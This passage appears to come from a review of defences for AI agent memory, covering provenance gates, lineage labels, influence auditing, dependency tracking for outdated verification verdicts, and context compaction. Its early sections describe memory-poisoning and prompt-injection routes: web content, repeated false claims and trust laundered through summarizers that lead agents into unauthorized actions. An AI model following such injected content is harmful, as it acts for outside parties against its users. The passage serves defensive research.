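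3. It takes the lowest trust level among them and allows the call only if that level is high enough for the risk class. Otherwise it refuses or asks the user to confirm.

An unrelated confirmation therefore can't authorize the call. In the billing example, the advice against staging could inform a plan but not authorize publication. The staging permission is a harder case because deploying to staging and publishing both have outside effects and both concern version 2.0. PPMF's design ties a confirmation to a target and a scope, but the experiments recorded only whether the user had confirmed. Xu and colleagues list narrower confirmations, such as limits on time or amount, as future work. To keep record 6 from authorizing publication, a developer would have to add the destination to the check.

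Without a defence, agents carried out the unauthorized action in 93% of 30 constructed attack cases with memories written by Qwen2.5-14B. With PPMF, they did so in none, and all 12 confirmed actions still succeeded. In a test web application where success required a real change on the server, agents carried out all 20 unauthorized actions without a defence. With PPMF, they carried out none and again completed every confirmed action.

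These zeros largely follow from the rules, because the attack cases are high-risk actions that no user confirmed, which PPMF blocks. The tests show that the implementation applies its policy after a model has rewritten the text, but not that a real deployment would label every source and action correctly. In cases derived from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on tool-using agents, agents without a defence completed only one of 24 confirmed actions, compared with all 24 under PPMF. A gate can only block actions, so this gain must come from other differences between the conditions, probably in the agents' memories and confirmation records.

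The tests with damaged metadata are more informative about deployment. When Xu and colleagues removed 20% of the provenance fields, PPMF treated the gaps as untrusted. No unauthorized actions succeeded, but only 81% of confirmed actions did. Wrong metadata was more harmful than missing metadata because it let unauthorized actions succeed. With 10% false confirmations, 8.8% of unauthorized actions succeeded, and with 10% of risk classes set too low, 11.2% did.

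PPMF also depends on retrieving the right memory, because it has no basis for allowing a confirmed action when the confirmation is missing from the search results. With 20 irrelevant memories in the store, confirmed actions succeeded 79% of the time when the agent retrieved 10 memories and 99% of the time when it retrieved 20.

### MemLineage: inheriting labels from parent memories

A digital signature can show that the agent wrote an entry and that nobody has altered it since. It can't show whether the agent was summarizing the user or a web page. MemLineage therefore signs each entry together with its trust label and its list of parents, which are the entries the model had in view when it wrote the new one. Each link has a weight w between 0 and 1 for how strongly the parent influenced the new text. The new entry c gets its label from this rule:

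trust(c) = max over parents p of 1[w(p, c) > τ] · trust(p)

The scale runs from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so the maximum selects the least trusted parent. The bracket equals 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. If the agent summarizes a web page and later summarizes that summary, each new entry inherits the external label as long as the weight of every link exceeds τ.

The label can disappear over a long chain of rewrites. Ouyang and Hou calculate an example in which the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% at each rewrite, giving 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the label survives four rewrites and disappears at the fifth. The entry then counts as trusted because, by default, MemLineage trusts entries without a strongly linked parent. A higher threshold therefore weakens the protection. Ouyang and Hou chose the weights for this example,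 so the calculation shows how the rule can fail but not how fast real weights decline.

The simplest setting avoids the problem by giving every parent a weight of 1, but this treats everything in the model's context as an influence and brings back some label creep. MemLineage limits the effect by checking individual inputs of a tool call. For a bank transfer, a trusted bill might authorize the recipient and the amount, while a note from an outside source in the same prompt can't authorize either. If the agent takes the recipient from the note, MemLineage can replace it with the one on the bill. If no trusted value exists, it blocks the transfer.

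Ouyang and Hou compared checking each input with blocking every sensitive action whenever the context contained untrusted content. Across 13 constructed cases, the blanket rule allowed none of the useful actions, while checking each input allowed nine. Both methods blocked all 13 values from untrusted sources. But the benchmark supplied the trusted values. A real harness would need labeled sources for them, such as a bank's own invoice records.

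Most of MemLineage's other results come from scripted runs without a language model. In these, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of memory attack, and the full system stopped all three. The tests with live models are small. In a workflow where one session summarized an outside document and a later one recalled the summary, GPT-5.3-Codex attempted the unauthorized action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence. MemLineage let none through, but with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 16%. The checks take about 0.2 milliseconds when writing an entry and less than a millisecond when verifying eight.

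The most serious weakness is that entries with no recorded parents are trusted by default. If the harness fails to record that a web page was in view, the agent's summary of the page looks like an original, trusted entry. Ouyang and Hou offer a strict mode that refuses sensitive actions based on entries without parents. This closes the gap but also blocks sensitive actions based on a reminder the user stored directly, since that entry has no parent either. The harness could accept the user's signed entries without parents and require parents only for entries written by the agent.

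### NeuroTaint: tracing influence after the run

PPMF and MemLineage check what supports an action. But outside content can change an agent's choice even when none of that content's words appear in the tool call. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, a search result leads the agent to call a different tool from the one it would normally use. NeuroTaint looks for this kind of influence as well as for copied text.

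While the agent works, NeuroTaint records where outside content enters and saves its labels with any memory the agent writes. A later session restores the labels when it retrieves the memory. After the run, NeuroTaint compares each sensitive action with the sources connected to it. It searches for exact markers and shared wording, then for similar meaning, including in small parts of a long document. If it finds nothing, it gives a language model the original history and a version with the outside content replaced by a neutral placeholder, and asks whether the agent would still have taken the same action after the replacement. NeuroTaint treats a "no" as evidence that the outside content influenced the action.

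Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Outside content influenced the action in half of the scenarios. NeuroTaint detected 187 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200. FIDES, an earlier system that tracks labels within a single run, detected 108 and raised 106 false alarms. FIDES treats any path from an outside source to a sensitive action as a sign of influence, which puts it at a disadvantage on a benchmark with many harmless paths. NeuroTaint's setup also used a stricter threshold for similarity of meaning under the policies for safe control cases (0.95 instead of 0.60), which may have reduced its false alarms.

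Most of NeuroTaint's misses occurred where repeated paraphrasing or delayed recall had weakened the resemblance to the source. It did worst with the memory product Mem0, finding seven of ten cases. Saving the label keeps the source available for comparison, but the auditor still has to recognize the source's influence on the action.

NeuroTaint reports influence whether or not the action was authorized, including cases where a web page might have influenced the agent's plan in a way the user welcomes. To separate the harmful cases, Cai and colleagues had language models review the 203 flagged scenarios. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the reviewer, NeuroTaint and the reviewer together identified 89.5% of the unsafe cases with no false alarms. Because this analysis happens after the action, it can help a developer find a leak or correct a memory but can't prevent the first harmful call.

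### Labels without a gate, and a gate without labels

Xu and colleagues removed parts of PPMF to find out which ones are necessary. The table gives the share of attack cases in which the unauthorized action went through. Memories written with source information stated in ordinary text where their content came from.

| Test cases and memory writer | No defence | Source information, no gate | Gate, no source records | Source information and a text filter | Full PPMF |
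|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, Qwen2.5-3B | 87% | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Synthetic, Llama3-8B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo traces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Describing the source in the text did not protect the agent in the first three rows. Xu and colleagues attribute the zero in the last row to how they converted the traces. The gate without source records stopped every attack, but in three of the four settings it also blocked every confirmed action, because it could not identify which actions the user had approved.

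In the fourth column, a filter that screened memories for source information before the agent acted was as safe as a gate at the tool call, and it blocked no confirmed actions. The ablation therefore shows that something must enforce the source information, but not that it must do so at the tool call. A filter that reads wording may be easier to deceive than a gate that reads platform records, but these results don't show a difference.

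The second column also tests only prose descriptions. AuthMem-Bench gave models structured labels with no gate, and six of its seven models almost never took the prohibited action. Structured labels can therefore work well on their own if the model follows them. GPT-5.4 mini took the prohibited action 33% of the time, which is the reason to add a gate, a program that applies the rule even when the model doesn't.

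A gate checks only the calls an agent makes, so it can't detect a skipped step directly. If "staging is unnecessary" leads the billing agent to skip the trial deployment, there is no call to block. The harness can cover this case by requiring a completed staging deployment before publication, but it would still miss skipped steps that no later call depends on.

### When a trusted intermediary repeats the claim

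The same questions arise when a memory stores how likely a claim is. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) studies Nous, a system that keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as a person's employer, and updates these probabilities with each new observation. On ordinary conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark, Nous was no more accurate than keeping the latest statement. It helped when observations contradicted each other and differed in reliability. On a test built from such cases, Nous scored 100, compared with 67 for keeping the latest statement and 90 for a language model reading the raw memories.

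Nous at first estimated reliability from wording, giving more weight to confident statements than to hedged ones. This made it easy to mislead, and a confidently worded false claim received a reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore capped reliability by source:

reliability = min(provenance, content)

Here *provenance* is the trust assigned to the source, and *content* is the estimate from the wording. With the cap, confident wording can no longer raise a claim above its source's trust level. When many untrusted messages repeated a false claim, every attack failed against Nous with the cap and succeeded against simpler memories.

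How well the cap on reliability protects against floods of repeated claims depends on how low it is. Suppose the billing agent is 95% sure that version 2.1 fails its test, and a web page states that 2.1 now passes. If the reliability r is the chance that a report is correct, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of "passes" by r / (1 − r). With r = 0.96, the factor is 24, and a single statement raises the probability of "passes" from 5% to 56%. With a cap of 0.5, the factor is 1, so the statement has no effect however often it is repeated. With a cap of 0.6, the factor is 1.5, and eight repetitions have slightly more effect than the single statement did at r = 0.96, if the memory counts them as independent.

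The same low cap would also make the agent ignore the page if someone really had repaired 2.1. The agent can't distinguish a legitimate correction from an attack when it has little trust in the source, so it would keep its outdated belief. It can avoid this by treating the page as a reason to run the test again. The test tool has the authority to correct the memory, so the agent can use the new result without raising its trust in the page.

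The cap fails if a trusted intermediary repeats the claim. If the agent's own summarizer restates the web page and the memory records the summarizer as the source, the claim gets the summarizer's higher cap, although the evidence is no better. Singh finds that the defence holds only if the original source's trust travels with the claim through every intermediary, so that the minimum still includes the web page. Nous doesn't implement this tracking, and Singh points to MemLineage's graph of parents as the kind of record it would need.

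## Recording what each conclusion rests on

An authority label records who supplied a claim, but even a claim from a trusted source can lose its support without anyone contradicting it. In the billing example, the verification tool passed version 2.0, and that result depends on key K (record 4). Suppose K's owner revokes the key weeks later in a notice that mentions only K. The memory then has one accurate record that version 2.0 passed its check and another that K is no longer valid. When the agent prepares to deploy 2.0, it searches for records about 2.0, finds the pass, and has no reason to look up K.

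Memory systems usually miss such consequences. *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on 100 simulated histories in which some facts depended on others. For example, a user's medication depended on a health condition, and the condition later changed. If the user had said which medication the new condition would require, the system should have named it. Otherwise, it should have answered that the medication was now uncertain. With GPT-4.1 mini running every system, the average score was 3% on the first kind of question and 1% on the second. Most systems had stored both the dependency and the change. Some failed to retrieve the change, while in others the model received it and still gave the old answer.

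The questions are hard, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60% and 81% on them when it received only the relevant facts. The best memory system, a text file maintained by Claude Opus 4.7, scored 32% and 59% on a smaller set and cost about 70 times as much as using GPT-4.1 mini. Opus wrote down what each fact depended on and updated the dependent facts as soon as a change arrived.

### Truth maintenance systems

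Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that stores each conclusion with its *justifications*, the sets of premises that support it. A conclusion is "in" while at least one justification holds and "out" otherwise. When a premise fails, the program relabels every conclusion that loses its support, directly or through other conclusions. Johan de Kleer's 1986 variant labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. "Version 2.0 is genuine" would carry the set "K is valid, the signature matches", so the program can immediately reject the conclusion in any situation where K is invalid.

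In these systems, the program that drew a conclusion also supplied its justification. Conversations rarely provide one in that form. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe their agent memory as a truth maintenance system for natural language. They say that a language model must work out from ordinary text how new evidence affects old records, and that the memory must keep withdrawn records because they may still correctly answer questions about the past. In their tests, a method that rewrote outdated memories in place answered 42% of questions about earlier states correctly, while methods that kept the old records scored at least 95%.

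A truth maintenance system can visit every stored conclusion, but a language-model agent reads only the few records that a search returns. Common memory products don't compensate for this. According to *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026), Mem0 overwrites or deletes a fact when a new one conflicts with it, and Zep marks single facts as invalid without re-evaluating the facts that depend on them.

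### Why the reader cannot detect the problem

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, present Tether, a memory that records what each verification verdict rests on. Their model of the world consists of objects with numbered versions, such as keys, libraries and services. A version v passes at time t under this condition:

passₜ(v) = ownₜ(v) ∧ passₜ(u₁) ∧ … ∧ passₜ(uₙ)

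Here u₁ to uₙ are the exact versions that v directly rests on, and ownₜ(v) is true unless v itself has failed, for example because someone revoked it. The symbol ∧ means "and". The definition is recursive because each u must pass the same test. Version 2.0 of the billing library rests on K, so it passes only if own(2.0) and own(K) are both true. A checkout service that uses 2.0 passes only if own(checkout), own(2.0) and own(K) are all true. Revoking K therefore makes K, version 2.0 and the checkout service fail, although the notice mentions only K.

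Suppose a search for 2.0 returns the same records whether or not the store contains the revocation of K, and none of them concerns K. The agent can't tell from these records whether K has been revoked, just as it can't distinguish two histories that share one summary. It might deploy 2.0 when K has been revoked, which is unsafe, or hold it back needlessly when K is still valid. It can avoid both errors only by running the check again, which is the work that memory was supposed to save.

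To avoid that work, something with access to the whole store has to change either the search results or, as Tether does, the contents of the returned record.

### Tether applied to key K

Tether stores facts as single sentences and verdicts as structured records. A verdict is true, false or null, where null means no conclusion is established. Each verdict also carries *derivation edges*, which are links to the exact versions it rests on.

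1. *Recording the pass.* The user pastes a release log stating that version 2.0 carries a signature made with K. The verification tool passes K and 2.0. After the session, a model reads the transcript and a few retrieved records, stores both verdicts as true, and gives the verdict on 2.0 an edge to K. The release log is still in view, so the model can copy the relation from it.
2. *Recording the revocation.* Weeks later, the notice about K arrives. The model changes the verdict on K to false. It doesn't have to find the verdict on 2.0, which remains true in the store.
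3. *Reading the memory.* The agent prepares to deploy 2.0, and the harness retrieves the verdict on it. Before the agent sees this record, a program follows the derivation edges through the entire store. It reaches K, finds the value false, and shows the agent null instead of true for version 2.0.
4. *Verifying again.* The agent no longer has a passing verdict, so it calls the verification tool. The tool reports that 2.0 does not pass, and the agent holds the deployment.
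5. *Recovering.* The release team signs the same package with a new key, L, and the next log records this. The tool now passes 2.0. The new verdict replaces the old one and has an edge to L, so the program no longer reaches K from 2.0 and shows the agent the pass. The user's permission to use staging has been in force throughout, and the agent can deploy.

Step 5 depends on L's name appearing in the log. Otherwise the model would probably copy the old edge to K, and Tether would withdraw a valid pass every time the agent read it.

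The search in step 3 needs no language model and took 0.07 milliseconds per request in tests. It never changes a verdict from false or null to true. A false notice that K has been revoked would therefore usually lead to some extra checks, not an unsafe deployment.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also tried other ways of using the same edges. When they showed the agent the records behind each verdict and let it draw its own conclusion, it published 2.6% of the objects that had failed because of something upstream, compared with 0.3% for Tether. When they stored the null permanently instead of computing it at each reading, the rate was 2.0%. Models that later updated the memory sometimes changed a stored null back to true and also left more failed objects marked as passing.

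Tether attaches edges only to verification verdicts. If someone repaired 2.1, Tether would not reopen the agent's choice of 2.0 over 2.1 (record 3), because that choice is a decision.

### How FALLOUT tests this

Wang, Wu and colleagues built FALLOUT, a program that generates simulated work histories, to test Tether. The histories contain objects from software supply chains, research projects and manufacturing. Their dependencies form chains, trees and other patterns, including hubs where a dozen objects depend on one. Later, a key, dataset or batch of material fails, or a new version replaces an old one. At least five sessions separate the failure from the verdicts it undermines, and any notice names only the object that failed.

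A language model writes the user's messages without being told what the experiment tests. An agent without memory then works through each history once, and every memory system processes the same recorded conversations. Afterwards, a user asks the agent to publish three to five objects. The agent can call a verification tool, which reports whether an object passes but not why. Its instructions are to reuse what memory establishes and to check only what memory leaves open. The list of passing objects comes from the generator, so the score doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

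The main dataset has 60 simulated worlds and 720 requests, covering 2,903 objects. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna played every role, including the user, the agent and the model that writes the memory.

### Results with a fact memory and with Tether

Wang, Wu and colleagues compared Tether with an otherwise identical memory without derivation edges. Before any failure, the agent using this fact memory made 0.28 checks per object instead of one and published nothing unsafe.

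After a failure, the agent published 62% of the objects that had failed because of something upstream. The rate rose with distance, from 55% for objects one step from the failure to 71% for those three or more steps away. With Tether, the agent published 4 of these 1,364 objects, or 0.3%.

In about three quarters of the fact memory's unsafe publications, the agent had seen no record of the upstream failure. When it had seen no such record, it published 645 of the 657 outdated verdicts that it accepted or rejected without a check. When it could see a record about the failed object, it still published 199 of 318. Retrieving the right record is not enough, because the agent often fails to connect it with the object it is about to publish.

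Tether made 2.54 checks per request, 37% fewer than the 4.05 needed to verify everything. The agent checked nearly every object whose support had failed, but only about one in seven of the unaffected ones. A simpler way to save checks would be to verify everything on some randomly chosen requests and use the fact memory on the rest. With the same number of checks as Tether, that mixture would publish 15% of all objects while they were failing, compared with 0.5% for Tether.

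In 11 of Tether's 15 unsafe publications, the failure originated in the object itself, not in something upstream. Each time, the user had mentioned the failure in passing while asking for something else, and the model writing the memory did not change the verdict.

### Other memory systems and simpler remedies

| Memory | Objects with an upstream failure that the agent published | Checks per object |
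|---|---|---|
| None, verify everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Fact memory | 62% | 0.27 |
| Fact memory, whole store in view | 25% | 0.30 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 9% | 0.83 |
| Fact memory, all verdicts flushed after a failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

A-Mem, which links related notes, and Graphiti, the graph software behind Zep, look fairly safe, but this is weak evidence of the quality of their memory because the agent checked most objects anyway when it used them. A-Mem showed the agent the name of the failed object in over 99% of the affected cases. In a separate dataset where the agent was instructed to trust memory, it published 37% of the objects with an upstream failure when using A-Mem, 26% with Graphiti and 12% with Tether.

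Graphiti also did not record some of the failures themselves. It stores facts as relations between two things, and "K has been revoked" mentions only one. Of 240 revocations, 56 produced no fact about the revoked object. With Mem0, the agent relied on memory more often and published 17% of even the objects that had failed directly.

These three products were not designed for this task and have no field for a verdict. They received the conversation without the raw tool results, but the agent's replies repeated almost all the verdicts. The comparison shows what happens when a developer uses them to avoid repeated checks. It doesn't rank them as general-purpose memories.

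Flushing every stored verdict after any failure is as safe as Tether and needs no edges, but it required 32% more checks because the agent had to verify all the unaffected objects again. In a deployment with frequent failures, flushing would come close to verifying everything. It may still be the better choice for a small store with rare failures because it is simple.

When both the agent and the model that writes the memory could see the whole store, a quarter of the objects with an upstream failure were still published. This is consistent with the agent's trouble connecting records it could see. Following dependencies mattered less in *PACMI*'s smaller test, where the prompt had room for five entries and each case had six older memories. Removing that step raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.057). The new evidence was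 usually in the model's prompt anyway.

### When the memory misses an edge

In the main dataset, the user states each relation in the same message that asks for verification, and Tether recorded 99.8% of the edges. In real work, a developer may describe how a library fits together in one conversation and ask for a check in another. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this second case with 20 more worlds.

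| When the user states the relation | Edges recorded | Objects with an upstream failure that the agent published |
|---|---|---|
| In the same session as the verification | 100% | 0.6% |
| In an earlier session | 84% | 9.4% |
| In a later session | 66% | 22.1% |

Tether's protection depends on having every edge between an object and the failure. The agent published 1 of 370 failing objects when all those edges were present, but 40 of 81 when at least one was missing.

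The edge is lost for different reasons depending on whether the relation or the verdict comes first. If the relation comes first, the model writing the verdict has to find the relation among the retrieved records. It added the edge in all 274 cases where the search returned the relation and in none of the 52 where it didn't. If the relation comes later, the model has to add an edge to an existing verdict. It often left the verdict unchanged even when the verdict was in its input, because its prompt called for updates only when a verdict's standing changed. Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest avoiding both problems by storing the edge with the relation, so that the program can join relations and verdicts when it reads the store, but they have not tested this.

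Longer chains are more likely to break. If each edge is missing with probability p, a chain of d edges is broken with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵈ. With 10% of edges missing, that is 27% for a chain of three. With the fact memory, the agent published in 71% of cases where the failure was three or more edges away, so with the missing edges one would expect it to publish in roughly 19% (0.27 × 0.71). When Wang, Wu and colleagues deleted edges at random, the results came close to this estimate. Across all distances, with 5%, 10% and 20% of the edges missing, the agent published 5.8%, 10.5% and 21.2% of the objects with an upstream failure.

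The model that writes the memory matters as much as the design. The next table shows the share of failing objects that the agent published when one model both wrote the memory and acted on it.

| Model | Upstream failure, fact memory | Upstream failure, Tether | Direct failure, fact memory | Direct failure, Tether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 62% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 20% | 0.6% | 0% | 1.0% |
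| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | 11% | 6.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 78% | 30% | 8.8% | 24% |

The weakest writer, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, missed 7% of the edges and 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing. With this model, Tether was still much safer than the fact memory for upstream failures but less safe for direct ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that an agent that must avoid even one bad publication should keep verifying everything when edges may be incomplete.

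All of FALLOUT's dependencies appear explicitly in the text. The benchmark therefore doesn't test relations that a person would infer from context.

### The cost and value of the version rule

Tether also withdraws a verdict when the store mentions a newer version of something the verdict rests on. The newer version is a reason to check the old one, not proof that it has failed. In the billing example, the store mentions version 2.1, so Tether would show the checkout service built on 2.0 as unsettled, even though 2.1 is the version that failed its test. If the agent checked the service and found that it passes, Tether would withdraw the verdict again at the next reading, because 2.1 would still be in the store. This rule withdrew 9.6% of the passing verdicts that were still correct. The share would probably be higher in real registries, where several healthy versions often coexist.

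Wang, Wu and colleagues also replayed 24 real security advisories for software written in Go, using the real dependency files of published libraries and invented services built on them. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for affected versions to be checked again, the agent published 62% of the objects that had an upstream failure with the fact memory and none with Tether.

When the user mentioned the advisory only in passing, both memories usually failed to mark the vulnerable versions, because the text gave a range instead of a list. With either memory, the agent published about two thirds of those versions. Tether still caught everything that depended on them, but only through the version rule, which applied because the store already contained the repaired release. Without that rule, the agent published 54% of the dependent objects. If a fresh passing check could switch off the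 rule, there would be less repeated work, but the change would have to preserve this protection. Wang, Wu and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Dependencies that nobody states, and alternative support

In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address the wider case of decisions and plans, where nobody writes out what each one rests on. In their example, an agent plans a review for 3 p.m. on Friday because the user is free that afternoon. The user later mentions a flight on Friday afternoon. That message contradicts the user's availability but doesn't mention the review.

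The StateGraph system looks for pairs of records that might depend on each other and asks a language model whether the second claim would still hold if the first no longer did and everything else stayed the same. The dependency is *strict* if the second claim would fail, and *weak* if the first record contributes to the second claim but other evidence still supports it or leaves it undecided. If the second claim is unaffected, StateGraph discards the link.

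This approach could cover the choice of version 2.0. If the failed test of 2.1 was the only reason, the dependency is strict, and repairing 2.1 reopens the choice. If the user also needed 2.0 for customers' systems, the choice would stand. Doyle's systems handled such cases by storing more than one justification for a conclusion. Tether doesn't handle them, because its pass condition requires every supporting version to pass. If either of two signatures were enough to show that 2.0 is genuine, Tether would still withdraw the pass when one key failed. The condition would need an "or" instead of the "and" between the keys.

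Wang, Zhao and colleagues built 50 test cases, and in 40 of them a change undermined further conclusions. On those 40, StateGraph had an F1 score of 79.5 for identifying the affected conclusions, compared with 64.3 for the best existing system in the test. F1 combines the share of affected conclusions a system finds with the share of its findings that are right. Without the check for alternative support, the share of valid conclusions that StateGraph wrongly withdrew rose from 5% to 21%.

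Recovering unstated dependencies is much harder than copying stated ones. StateGraph's F1 for the edges themselves was only 61.7, and its initial search missed more than a third of the true edges. It uses the same language model to propose an edge, judge it and look for other support, so one error can pass through all three steps. Wang, Zhao and colleagues did not run significance tests and no longer have a record of how many runs their averages include. Tether, StateGraph and *PACMI* share a first author and several co-authors, so their agreement on the value of tracking dependencies is not independent confirmation.

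### Repairing what was built on a failed conclusion

Tether stops the agent from relying on an outdated verdict, but it doesn't repair summaries or reverse actions that already used it. Two systems that Wang, Wu and colleagues cite do more of this repair and reversal, but they require an explicit report of which record failed and a declared list of dependencies. An ordinary conversation doesn't supply these, so the Tether team left both systems out of its comparison.

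*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats each kind of dependent record differently. Suppose an agent learns from a faulty tool that an order qualifies for a refund, writes this into a customer profile and pays the refund. When someone withdraws the original claim, MemTX revokes any beliefs derived from it and sets the profile aside to be rebuilt from the remaining sources. It records an obligation to undo reversible tool actions, but doesn't undo them itself, and flags the others as irreversible. MemTX never repairs anything whose derivation the memory failed to record.

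*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) removes every item that depends on a deleted, corrected or migrated source before repairing any of them, so that the agent can't act on outdated material. It then rebuilds what it can and returns an item to use only if the item passes validation and everything it needs has also been repaired. In tests with tool-use records, it restored between 22% and 45% of the items for which it had a repair method, depending on how the source had changed. Many items therefore stayed out of use, which is safe but leaves the agent with less to work from.

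With complete dependency records, no outdated item remained available after the repair. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the edges from those records, 17.7% of the affected items remained available. One missing edge near the source can hide every item further along the chain from the repair.

Repair can also extend to the agent's current task. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a method that works out which claims, plans and tool results still have independent support, then repeats only the affected steps. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) applies a similar idea to conversation by testing whether the recorded support for a proposed reply is still valid. Both methods can follow only recorded links.

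### A recorded justification is not proof of a cause

A derivation edge from version 2.0 to K means that 2.0's verification pass would lose its support if K failed. It doesn't show that information about K caused any of the agent's actions. This hardly matters for a verification verdict, because the signature determines whether 2.0 is genuine regardless of the agent's reasoning.

The difference between what justifies a choice and what caused it matters more for the agent's own decisions. Suppose the memory records that the agent chose version 2.0 because 2.1 failed its database test. A model may have written that explanation after the choice, when the failed test was the most sensible reason available. The agent might actually have chosen 2.0 because a web page recommended it, or because the model tends to prefer the older of two releases. The recorded reason could still be a good one, and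 the agent should still reconsider if 2.1 is fixed. But an investigator can't tell from the recorded reason whether the web page influenced the choice.

StateGraph's counterfactual check covers whether a claim would still have support, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have decided differently either. NeuroTaint, the auditing tool by Cai and colleagues, comes closer by assessing whether the agent would have acted the same way without the outside content, but its answer is also a language model's judgment about a run that never took place.

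A more direct check would restore the agent's exact prompt from before the decision, make a second version with one observation removed or changed, and run the agent many times on both versions. If the agent chose 2.0 in 90% of runs with the failed test in the prompt and 40% without it, the test result strongly influenced the choice under those conditions. The harness has to archive the full prompt for this, because a summary may have lost or reworded the observation.

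Even such reruns can miss a cause. If the failed test and the web page would each have led the agent to choose 2.0, removing only one doesn't change the choice, so an investigator has to remove both to see the effect. To withdraw outdated conclusions, a harness only has to check whether each conclusion still has enough support, not which evidence caused it. It can do this using a recorded justification, if the record is correct and complete.

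## Choosing what to drop without breaking dependencies

A derivation edge is useful only while the agent can still reach the record at its other end. When the context window fills up, the harness has to remove records, and common methods choose them by age or by similarity to the current step. These methods don't check whether the remaining records depend on the removed ones.

### A token budget for the six records

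Suppose the billing agent is about to deploy version 2.0 to staging, and the harness can carry forward 900 tokens of history. The token counts in this table are invented.

| Record | Tokens | By age or similarity | With dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The user forbids publishing for now | 30 | Dropped | Kept |
| 2. Version 2.1 fails its database test | 600 | Dropped | Kept |
| 3. The agent chooses 2.0 "because of that failure" | 50 | Kept | Kept |
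| 4. Version 2.0 passes verification with key K | 120 | Kept | Kept |
| 5. A web page calls staging unnecessary | 700 | Kept | Dropped |
| 6. The user permits deploying 2.0 to staging | 20 | Kept | Kept |
| Total kept | 1,520 in all | 890 | 820 |

If the harness prioritizes the newest records, it keeps 6, 5, 4 and 3. A similarity search for "deploy 2.0 to staging" would probably select the same four, because each mentions version 2.0 or staging. Record 2 is about version 2.1, and record 1 is about publishing.

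Record 3 survives in both cases, but "that failure" no longer refers to anything. The memory still shows that the agent chose 2.0 because something failed, but not what failed. If a colleague then reports that 2.1 passes its database test, the agent can't tell that its reason for choosing 2.0 no longer applies.

The harness can prevent this by adding a condition to the selection. Let xᵢ be 1 if it keeps record i and 0 if not, cᵢ the record's length, vᵢ its estimated value for the next steps and B the budget:

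maximize Σ vᵢxᵢ subject to Σ cᵢxᵢ ≤ B, and xⱼ ≤ xᵢ whenever record j rests on record i

For the choice of version, the last condition is x₃ ≤ x₂, so the harness may keep the decision only if it keeps the test result. If it also pins the user's two instructions, it can keep every record except the web page. Dropping that page breaks no dependency because no other record depends on it.

With a budget of 500 tokens, the test result in record 2 no longer fits. The condition would then remove record 3 as well, and the agent might start choosing a version again. A better solution is to allow a short form of record 2, such as the log line that names the version, the test and the result, with the address of the archived log. If that takes 40 tokens, the five records take 260 in total. The short form lets the agent see that a repair of 2.1 matters, but the agent would have to open the log to find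 out why the test failed.

### What agents do differently after compaction

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu et al., 2026) measured how compaction changes an agent's behaviour on AppWorld, a benchmark in which the agent operates simulated applications through their APIs. The applications keep their data, so the agent can look up anything it has forgotten. MiniMax-M3 both acted as the agent and wrote the summaries, using a compaction loop adapted from OpenClaw.

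One experiment compared an agent's next action under four versions of the same history. The first was the full history. The other three began with an older summary and either kept the later interactions word for word, merged them into the summary, or left them out. The researchers sampled 24 actions from each version and measured how far the mix of actions differed from the mix under the full history, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.149 with the later interactions word for word, 0.233 with the updated summary, and 0.289 without them. The updated summary therefore preserved only about 40% of the effect that the word-for-word record had on the agent's choices.

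In a second experiment, the agent carried out its actions. At 590 compaction points, the researchers restored the applications to the same state and ran the agent for up to five actions, either with the recent history intact or with the summary. With the summary, the agent's first action caused an error 10.8 percentage points more often. It also repeated an earlier call 3.1 percentage points more often at the first action, and this difference grew at the second.

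Agents also had trouble recognizing that they had finished. The researchers resampled the last decision of each run. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 45% of samples when it worked from a summary, 67% with the full history and 77% with only the most recent turns.

These experiments show that recent interactions lose influence once they are summarized, which is different from losing an old observation. Min and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish information that was omitted, distorted, or available to the agent but unused. In their first set of 147 tasks, keeping only the newest turns worked as well as summarizing at budgets from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. It fell far behind only at the tightest budget, where the agent solved 42% of tasks, compared with 73% with summarizing.

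Recency looks worse in their final test, which used 168 other tasks and a budget of 4,096 tokens. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

| History given to the agent | MiniMax-M3, all | MiniMax-M3, hard | Kimi-K2.7-Code, all | Kimi-K2.7-Code, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 85.7 | 75.4 | 82.7 | 77.8 |
| Newest turns only | 63.7 | 33.3 | 58.3 | 27.8 |
| Summary, OpenClaw's prompt | 71.4 | 60.3 | 46.1 | 25.4 |
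| Summary, TRACE's prompt | 77.1 | 63.5 | 84.5 | 72.2 |

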